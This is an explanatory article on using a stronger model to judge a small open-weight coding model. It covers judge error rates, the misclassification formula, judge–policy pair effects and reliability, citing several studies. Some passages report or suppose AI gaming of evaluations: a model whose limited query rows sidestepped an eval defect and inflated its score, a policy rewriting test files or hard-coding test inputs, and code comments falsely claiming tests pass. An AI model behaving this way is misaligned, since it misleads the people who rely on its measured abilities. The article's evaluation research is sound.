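# Using a stronger model to judge a smaller open-weight coding model: how the pairing affects measured scores

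## Policies, judges and rollouts

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model (LLM) to score the output of another. When the output is code, a coding model attempts a programming task and a second model judges the attempt, returning a verdict, a number or a preference. The resulting score depends on both models. Researchers use these scores to compare models, pick the best of several attempts and choose training data. Often the coding model is a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, while the judge is a much stronger closed model that another company offers only as a paid service.

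The *policy* is the model whose behaviour is being measured, here the small coding model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing the next action. The *judge* is the model that reads the policy's work and scores it. A *judge–policy pair* is one judge scoring one policy under a fixed prompt and fixed criteria.

### One task, from prompt to score

In an example task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password. The policy receives a description of the bug and access to a copy of the code. A language model only produces text, so it also needs a *scaffold*, a program that runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back and repeats this until the model submits its work. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold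 together.

Suppose the policy opens the file behind the login form, searches for where the site compares passwords, confirms that the site accepts an empty password, edits the form's code to refuse empty and missing passwords, runs the tests, and submits with a one-line summary. The complete record of this attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and final code, is a *rollout*. Other writers call it a trial, a trajectory or a transcript.

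An *execution check* runs the code to decide whether a rollout passes. Anthropic's example uses two tests, which check that the site refuses an empty password and a missing one. Our rollout passes both. But suppose the site's mobile app logs people in through a different, shared function, which the policy viewed in its second step but did not change. An empty password still works there, and neither test covers it.

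Sampling is random, so the same policy might fix the bug properly on its next attempt. For this reason, researchers usually take several rollouts per task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass^*k*, the chance that all of them succeed, is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@1 is the plain success rate.

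### The forms a judgment takes

The judge receives the task, some or all of the rollout, and usually a *rubric*, the written criteria it must apply. The same login rollout could draw any of these answers, depending on what the prompt requests:

| Form | Question for the judge | Plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Does this change close the hole? | Reject |
| Score from 0 to 10 | How good is this fix? | 5 |
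| Rubric checklist | Does the form refuse empty passwords? Missing ones? Is every login route safe? Is unrelated code untouched? Did the agent run the tests? | 4 of 5 |
| Choice between two rollouts | Is this better than a rollout that repaired the shared function? | No, the other is better |
| Label on one step | Was the edit in step four sound? | No, it left the shared function open |

All of these answers are defensible, even though they describe the same rollout. Over a thousand such rollouts, the policy would score 100% on the tests, 0% with an accept-or-reject judge, 50% on the ten-point scale and 80% on the checklist. A judged score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the judge had to answer.

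In practice, rubrics often mix the checklist with the numerical scale. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate rollouts from 1 to 5 on four criteria, then averaged the ratings. The criteria were planning, grounding (whether the agent based its claims about the code on things it had looked at), reflection after a failed action, and efficiency. GPT-4o received the bug report and the agent's steps but not the reference solution or the final test result, so it could not simply copy that result.

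A judge that chooses between two rollouts doesn't have to decide what a score of 5 means, but its choice doesn't show how good either rollout is, since one wins even when both are bad. The choice can also depend on which rollout is shown first. Li and colleagues compared 900 pairs of rollouts, using software-engineering students and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 as raters, and showed every pair in both orders. The preference flipped with the order in 176 pairs, almost a fifth, which they counted as ties.

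### Why use a judge when tests exist

Tests are the obvious first choice for grading code because they are fast, cheap and repeatable. A model judge may grade the same solution differently the second time, and it needs calibration against human graders. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, uses only tests. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. The reason to add a judge therefore has to be that it can assess something the tests don't measure.

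*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges as a substitute when thorough human review and adequate test coverage are both unavailable. Developers also use judges to rank candidate fixes before paying to compile and run any of them.

Even when tests exist, they may be too weak. The mobile-app example above is invented, but Li and colleagues found something similar with a bug in mypy, a tool that checks Python programs for type errors. Two rollouts passed the tests, but only one fixed the bug, a timing-dependent crash. That rollout traced the crash to a missing flag and fixed it in a single line. The other duplicated some lookup code and left the timing failure in place. Claude Sonnet-5 compared the two and preferred the one that fixed the crash.

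Execution checks can fail good work too. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* reports a score of 61% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open coder, on the short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. That was the worst of five models. Two-thirds of the failures turned out to be correct code with an explanation pasted after it, which the testing program then tried to run. This would account for about 26 of the 39 missing percentage points. (Repairing the testing program is a better remedy than hiring a judge, but somebody has to read the rollouts to find out that it needs repair.)

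A misleading gain can arise the same way. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a newer model score well above its predecessor. The transcripts showed that the newer model routinely limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

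A policy could also pass both login tests dishonestly, by rewriting the test files or by adding a special case for the exact inputs the tests send. The cheating would be visible only in the rollout.

Finally, a test result carries almost no information about readability, process or intent. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* notes that when a pass rate drops, developers can't tell from the total whether the agent misread an ambiguous prompt, skipped the tests before submitting or invented a command-line option. Passing rollouts can also differ greatly. Li and colleagues describe two successful attempts at one task, one that took 36 steps and another that took 73, with many interrupted and forcibly terminated processes. On another task, two rollouts made the identical one-line change, but one reproduced the bug, ran the existing test and wrote new ones, while the other stopped without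 confirming that any test passed.

Differences between rollouts that pass their tests seem to matter for training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on sets of 1,024 passing rollouts. The model scored 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified with no extra training, 24.8% after training on randomly chosen rollouts, and 28.4% after training on the rollouts GPT-4o had rated highest. Every rollout in both sets had passed its tests, so the sets could not have been distinguished by test results. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because they trained each version only once and the 3.6-point difference between the two trained versions is 18 tasks out of 500.

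Tests are still needed. According to Anthropic, evaluators usually check correctness with unit tests and assess the overall quality of the code with an LLM rubric.

### Why the judge is usually the stronger model

A small open model is convenient to use as a policy. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. The model has 26 billion parameters and runs on a MacBook. Thinking Machines charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

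Small open models are not always cheaper to run than closed ones, because they can use a great many tokens. On Artificial Analysis's general test suite, Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 and costs $0.59 per task, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28 and costs $0.15. A stronger reason than price to choose an open model is that a developer can change its weights, including by using the judge's scores as a training reward, and can sample as many rollouts as the available hardware allows.

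Small coding models also fail often enough that a judge has many failed attempts to tell apart from successful ones. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model resolves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, and that no open model under 100 billion parameters does better.

People mostly choose a judge for its accuracy, and they assume that a model able to solve a task will also recognise a correct solution. Some evidence supports this. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work by Crupi and colleagues in which large closed models such as GPT-4-turbo were consistently the most reliable judges of code, while smaller or open models often accepted incorrect code. Weaker judges can also fail to follow the output format. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, one general-purpose Qwen model returned a verdict in the required format for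 only about 44% of inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a very small model specialised for code, did so for about 99%, so size is not the only factor. A model that is stronger in general may still misjudge a particular coding model's work.

How much stronger the judge is likely to be depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days, using an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

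Those are the largest open models, and a small coder is further back. Artificial Analysis, in *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, gives the best open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters a score of 300 on the same index. Closed models must have passed 300 no later than they passed 323, so the best small models trail by at least 177 days, or roughly six months, and probably by more. (Differences of a few points mean little here. Nanbeige4.3-33B has 299 in that table and 306 in another version of it, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.)

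The lag also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the leading open models in general capability as of May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI warned in August 2025 that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to specific benchmarks, so a small coding model's published scores may overstate its ability.

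### What judging costs

A strong judge is expensive at scale, mainly because rollouts are long. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of having GPT-4o judge a public collection of 258,134 coding rollouts. They assumed 28,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per rollout, at $2.50 and $10 per million tokens respectively. Each rollout would cost 7 cents for the input and 0.2 cents for the written scores, for a total of about $18,600.

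The true figure would probably be higher. The average of 28,000 tokens comes from rollouts that had already survived a cap of 32,768 tokens, and only about a quarter of the passing rollouts got through that cap and the removal of duplicates. An output of 200 tokens also leaves little room for the judge to reason before it answers. At the same prices, every extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per rollout would add about $2,600. Sorting the rollouts into pairs and showing each pair in both orders would double the reading. (The rollouts in this collection came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is not a small model, but the bill depends on their length and not on which model wrote them.)

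Li and colleagues built a cheaper substitute for the judge, a formula that scores a rollout from its log using signals such as repeated commands and how quickly the agent narrows its search. Scoring the whole collection this way costs 10 to 20 cents in computing time. A model trained on data chosen by the formula scored 27.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 28.4% with data chosen by the judge. But the formula does not assess whether a fix is correct, and in the mypy case it ranked the rollout that left the crash in place above the one that repaired it.

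## The score as a product of judge and policy

Even a strong judge makes mistakes, and a judged score depends on them as well as on how often the policy succeeds. When the judge only accepts or rejects, a short formula describes this relationship exactly.

### From true success rate to judged rate

Let *p* be the policy's true success rate, the share of its rollouts that are correct, and let *q* be the judged rate, the share that the judge accepts. Two rates describe this judge's accuracy on this policy's rollouts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct rollouts that the judge accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect rollouts that it rejects.

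Take 1,000 rollouts from a policy with *p* = 0.40, so that 400 are correct and 600 are not. A lenient judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70 accepts 380 of the correct rollouts. It also fails to reject 30% of the incorrect ones, which adds 180. The policy scores 0.56, although its true success rate is 0.40. In general, every accepted rollout is either a correct one or an incorrect one that got through, so

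*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR)

The formula is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. The paper credits the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 were using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is.

On the same 1,000 rollouts, a strict judge with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95 accepts 320 correct rollouts and 30 incorrect ones, so the policy scores 0.35. This is 21 points lower than before, although the policy hasn't changed.

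Wrong acceptances raise the score and wrong rejections lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. They cancel completely when *p* equals (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates any success rate below 0.75 and understates any rate above it. The errors cancel at a success rate of about 0.86 for our lenient judge and 0.20 for our strict one.

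Small coding models often have low success rates, so wrong acceptances can greatly inflate their measured scores. If *p* were 0.10, the lenient judge would report 0.365, and nearly three-quarters of the rollouts it accepted would be wrong.

### Comparing two policies

If the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both policies, the judged gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect work equally often. For the lenient judge, *J* is 0.65, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13. As long as *J* is above zero, shared error rates can shrink a gap but can't widen or reverse it.

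Different error rates can do both. In these two invented comparisons, the judge accepts 95% of correct rollouts from every policy, and only the TNR varies:

| Policy | *p* | TNR | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Weaker | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

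The true gap between the stronger and weaker policies is 20 points, but the judged gap is 29. This could happen if the stronger policy's failures were subtle and the weaker policy's were obvious. Policy A is 5 points better than policy B but scores 10 points lower. A smaller difference in TNR than the one in the table would also reverse their order. With everything else fixed, B outscores A once B's TNR falls below about 0.78, which is 7 points below A's.

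Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where judges ranked two models in the wrong order, though on biology questions, not code. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and judges read their reasoning with the final answer removed. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma's responses and 82.6% of Qwen's. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 11.5 points.

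Most of the reversal came from the true-positive rates. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 31B accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct responses too, which suggests that something about those responses caused the rejections, and not a quirk of one judge. (The judges were assessing whether the reasoning led to the right answer, so a correct answer with thin reasoning would count as a judge error here.)

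A judge can also get the gap between two models' scores right by luck, if its errors cancel out. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma 2.5 points ahead, close to the true gap of 2.6, because it substantially overestimated both models by nearly the same amount.

With code, too, judges' errors depend on who wrote it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code, but on average they overestimated the correctness of code from each language model.

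### The additive model for graded scores

A judge that gives marks out of ten has no true-positive rate, so researchers usually model graded scores as a sum. Average all the scores that one judge gives one policy and call the result the cell mean. Then

cell mean = overall mean + judge severity + policy quality + pair effect

Severity is the judge's average score over all policies minus the overall mean, so a strict judge has a negative value. Policy quality is the policy's average score over all judges minus the overall mean. The pair effect is what remains of the pair's mean score after subtracting the overall mean, severity and policy quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this model and requires the pair effects to sum to zero for each judge and for each policy. Without such constraints, different values of the terms could produce the same mean scores.

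In this invented example, the overall mean score is 6. The lenient judge adds one point and the strict judge subtracts one. Policy A scores one point higher than B, and B scores one point higher than C.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, severity only | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Strict judge, severity only | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Lenient judge, with pair effects | 7.2 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
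| Strict judge, with pair effects | 6.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Severity alone changes every score in a row by the same amount, so both judges rank the policies A, B, C. The pair effects in the lower rows are 0.8 points each, smaller than the difference in severity, but they put B ahead of A under the lenient judge and widen A's lead under the strict judge from 1 point to 2.6. Averaged over the two judges, the policies still score 7, 6 and 5.

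Some versions of the model add the terms on a different scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. In this model, the log-odds of receiving one mark rather than the mark just below equal the quality of the work minus terms for the rater's severity, the criterion, and that step of the scale. This avoids a problem with raw marks, which cannot exceed ten. A strict judge and a lenient one must therefore converge on excellent work, which would look like a pair effect in a table of averages.

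In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models, including the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then score all the answers from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five policies, the most lenient judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave 8.99 and the most severe, GPT-5.2, gave 7.55. The judges also disagreed about which model was best: Gemini came first or joint first under three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Llama judge, and GPT-5.2 under its own judgment.

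The largest pair effect in the table occurs when Qwen judges itself. Qwen's answers averaged 7.13 across the five judges, the scores Qwen gave averaged 7.96 across the five policies, and the overall mean was 8.22. With no pair effect, Qwen would have given itself 7.96 + 7.13 − 8.22 = 6.87. It gave itself 8.02, so the pair effect is +1.15.

Zhu and colleagues call this pattern consistent with self-preference, which may be right, but it could also come from Qwen's narrow range of scores. Qwen gave all five policies between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that gives every policy about eight will appear to overrate the weakest and underrate the strongest, whichever models they are. A pair effect is the residual left by the additive model, and the model doesn't explain its cause.

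### Four things that people call judge bias

People use "judge bias" for severity, random error, pair effects and sensitivity to presentation. The remedies differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

Judges can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the strictest 189 points below. All twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because adding 100 points to every score leaves it unchanged. For code, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models judged hardware designs and wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. For a policy with *p* = 0.40, that range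 alone would lower the share of rollouts that are both correct and accepted from 0.39 to 0.16.

Random error is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same work again. In Sunkavalli's data it accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for severity and 14.3% for judges disagreeing about particular essays. Much of it came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the random error, depending on the judge. It moved no judge's average by more than 9 points in 1,000, so a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still far too strict.

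Repeated runs average out random error but not systematic error, such as that from the choice of judge or rubric wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings from three judges under four wordings of one rubric. Agreement between repeated runs of the same judge and wording was 0.91 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when other judges and wordings were treated as equally acceptable. Five runs of one judge raised it to 0.78, while one run from each of three judges raised it to 0.87. These figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation.

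(Repeats have to be real repeats. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service relaying requests to the judges had stored earlier responses and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls. This made random error look like zero.)

The policy's sampling also adds random error. Zhu and colleagues found that variation between attempts at the same question was largest for Qwen, the smallest of their five models, and close to zero for Gemini and Claude. Extra rollouts are therefore more useful when measuring a small policy.

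Extra rollouts and extra tasks don't reduce the pair effect, since the judge brings the same tendency to each of them. Anand works out what this means for a single judge. As the number of questions grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking approaches

variance of policy quality / (variance of policy quality + variance of pair effects)

and can't go higher. Anand estimated these variances by having nine judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5. (A system here was a model with a particular prompt configuration.) On MT-Bench questions the limit was 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current-generation judges in it, so weak and outdated judges caused a good part of the problem. With all nine judges included, and depending on the question set, two systems had to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points before one judge could reliably separate them, even with unlimited questions.

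Asking the judge to choose between two answers raised this limit to 0.986, nearly removing it, in a smaller test with 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

A judge is sensitive to presentation if its verdict changes when the quality of the work doesn't. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang reversed the order of two answers. The very small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. For code, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges were more likely to accept a program when its variable names were longer or when a comment declared the code correct.

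The judge's instructions also affect scores, and the effect varies by judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the combination of judge and strategy explained 5.6%. The definition of a judge–policy pair therefore fixes the prompt and the rubric.

Sensitivity to presentation can cause a pair effect. Suppose a policy habitually ends its code with a comment saying that all tests pass. If these comments raise only one judge's scores, the policy has a pair effect with that judge. If they raise every judge's scores, the policy appears better than it is regardless of the judge. An experimenter can check whether the comments affect the scores by deleting only the comments and having the judges evaluate the code again.

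### What one pair cannot show

One judge scoring one policy produces a single average, which is not enough to determine the four unknown terms in the additive model. Accept-or-reject judging has the same problem, with one known number, *q*, and three unknown ones. A judged rate of 0.56 is equally consistent with *p* = 0.40 under our lenient judge, *p* = 0.56 under a perfect judge, and *p* = 0.68 under our strict judge. Collecting ten times as many rollouts would measure the 0.56 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

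Reliability statistics can miss a judge's errors, and they also depend on the answers being judged. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct marks were known, and got 4.72% of the marks wrong. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 on its marks and 0.523 on the error-free ones, so the measure did not reveal the errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the same measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

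Scoring more policies with the same judge removes the judge's severity from the differences between their scores, but those differences still mix quality with pair effects. Similarly, if several judges score a single policy, the differences between their scores mix severity with pair effects.

A fully crossed design, in which every judge scores every policy, separates the terms. Ideally, all the judges read the same rollouts, so that differences between their scores can't come from variation between rollouts. Row averages then give the severities, column averages give the policy qualities, and the remainders are the pair effects. Two judges and two policies are enough for a basic check for pair effects. In the invented table with pair effects, the lenient judge scores A 0.6 points lower than B, and the strict judge scores A 2.6 points higher. If the judges differed only in severity, these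 two gaps would be equal.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) builds the same comparison into a regression with terms for the grader, the model it grades and the combination of the two. The regression also gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty, which matters because a few scores that are high by chance can look like a pair effect. Repeated runs also help because, as Anand points out, a single run can't distinguish a judge's stable reaction to one system's answer to one question from chance.

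The number of scores needed grows quickly when every judge scores every model. The MT-Bench table from Zhu and colleagues has only 25 cells but required 20,000 scores, because each of the five judges scored ten attempts by each of the five models at each of the 80 questions.

Whether a pair effect counts as an error depends on what the score is used to claim. If a developer wants to know only how a particular panel of judges would score a policy, the panel's stable preferences are part of what the score should measure. In Kishore's simulation, narrowing the claim in this way raised the reliability of the combined score from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure does not apply to claims about how well the policy writes code.

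A crossed design also can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, because the additive model counts it as policy quality. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all the simulated judges, and the reliability analysis treated the extra marks as real differences between answers. Fiedler's two judges both ranked Qwen above Gemma on biology, so a crossed table of their scores would have shown agreement on the wrong order. The answer key exposed the mistake. For code, trustworthy execution checks can serve as the answer key by showing which rollouts in each cell are correct, so that the experimenter can calculate a separate TPR and TNR for each judge–policy pair.

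## How well a stronger model tells correct code from incorrect code

People who use a strong model to judge a small coder usually expect the judged rate to be close to the true success rate. The reasoning behind this expectation has four steps:

1. The judge can solve more tasks than the policy.
2. A model that can solve a task can also check a solution to it.
3. A weak policy makes obvious mistakes, so its failures are easy to catch.
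4. The judge therefore accepts nearly all the correct rollouts and very few incorrect ones.

The judge nearly always solves more tasks overall than the smaller model, because people choose judges for that reason. But if the judge solves 80% of the tasks, it still has to score the smaller model's code on the 20% that the judge can't solve.

### Does being able to solve a task help a model check it?

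Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested whether models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers, and whether weak models' mistakes are easier to catch. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. None of the problems involved writing code, but the researchers expect similar results wherever correctness is clearly defined.

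Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times, then judged a sample of all the models' answers, including its own. The sample contained eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible. The judge saw the problem and one answer but no reference solution, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with a verdict. This gave a TPR and a TNR for each of the 225 combinations of judge and answering model.

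Over all problems together, models that solved more problems were also better judges, almost in proportion. The measure here was balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. The pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, meaning the average share of attempts that solved them:

- **Medium problems (40–50% of attempts succeed):** judging improved steadily with the judge's own ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
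- **Hard problems (10–30%):** ability hardly helped. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, and on the reasoning benchmarks the judges did worse than guessing.
- **Easy problems (80–90%):** judging improved in proportion until the judge's own success rate reached about 90%. Beyond that, small gains in ability brought large gains in judging.

All the judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems (a higher TPR), while the TNR showed no clear trend with difficulty. The judges' written reasoning suggests this is because they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a judge that got the wrong answer would reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

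A low TPR on hard tasks may not matter much for a small policy's overall score, because the policy rarely solves those tasks, so the judge has few correct rollouts to reject. It matters more if the developer wants to collect the rare successes, for example as training data.

For code, the link between solving and checking looks weaker. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. The problems came from programming competitions, and the responses came from strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair consisted of solutions to a problem, repairs to a faulty program, or unit tests. Execution checks determined which solutions and repairs were correct. General-purpose judges had to write their own answer before picking the better response. They saw each pair in both orders, and guessing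 would score 50%.

| Judge | Thinking model? | Solutions | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
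| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

A thinking model is trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, beat every non-thinking judge in the table, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a specialised coding model, and Self-Taught-70B, which Meta trained specifically to judge. Training thinking models to judge did not help them either. RM-R1-32B, a thinking model trained as a judge, averaged 62.6%, well below the general-purpose QwQ-32B.

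These models are old now, and stronger judges would presumably score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only 62% of the hardest solution pairs correctly, but Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair wrong, which partly explains low scores on those pairs.

### Are a weak policy's mistakes easier to catch?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nearly every judge rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when they came from stronger models, in all three subjects tested. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers a judge accepted, was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly for stronger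 answering models.

The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, which made their wrong answers convincing.

So a weak policy's mistakes are easier to catch, but the judge still accepted almost a third of Llama's wrong answers. TNRs this far apart would also exaggerate the stronger model's lead, as in the earlier invented comparison. With true success rates of 0.40 and 0.60 and a TPR of 0.90 for both models, the measured gap would be 32 points instead of 20.

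If a developer keeps only the answers the judge accepts, the same difference in TNR narrows the quality gap between the smaller and larger models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's success rate was 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points, because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's mistakes.

A stronger filter isn't always much better than a weaker one. GPT-4o had little advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the answering model was strong. In those cases, neither filter raised the success rate by more than about 10 points.

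Some evidence suggests that weak models' mistakes are also easier to catch in code. Jiang and colleagues compared their benchmark with older ones built from the code of weaker models such as GPT-4o. Every judge in the comparison did better on the older benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on one of them. But the older benchmarks also contain easier programming problems, which could explain part of the difference.

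The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges. The choice of problems may also explain the gap, because the benchmark only included a problem if the same model had both solved it and failed it, so a stronger coder's pairs probably come from harder problems.

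That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of which model wrote the code varied between judges. In a harder test, the judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code, QwQ-32B succeeded 73.7% of the time and RM-R1-32B 51.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, RM-R1-32B was slightly ahead, by 39.4% to 37.5%. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on one model's code could therefore choose the wrong judge for another model's code.

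### Comparing judged rates with test results

Running the code is the most direct way to check the expectation that the judged rate will be close to the true rate. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, an earlier experiment by Crupi and colleagues, did this with eight models, from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to GPT-4-turbo. The models wrote functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems. Each model then judged all the functions, along with human-written ones, from the problem description alone.

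Even GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and only 72% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the incorrect functions and only 46% of the correct ones. Youden's *J*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was therefore 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python. If these rates applied equally to two coding models, a true gap of 20 points in the share of correct functions would shrink to about 4 points in Java and 2 in Python. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was also low, at 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

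Six of the policies were open coding models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, so judging them with GPT-4-turbo is close to the pairing that developers use today. Although GPT-4-turbo was the stronger model, it overestimated their success rates in Java by 19 to 30 points.

Crupi and colleagues also examined a sample of the eight judges' errors by hand. When a judge accepted bad code, the most common reasons were that it missed a bug (37%), did not have other code the function depended on (32%), or had an ambiguous task description (27%). When a judge rejected good code, it had most often invented a problem, for example by criticising a statement that wasn't in the program (33%). The judges did no better on functions that depended only on the standard library, so missing context doesn't explain the poor results overall.

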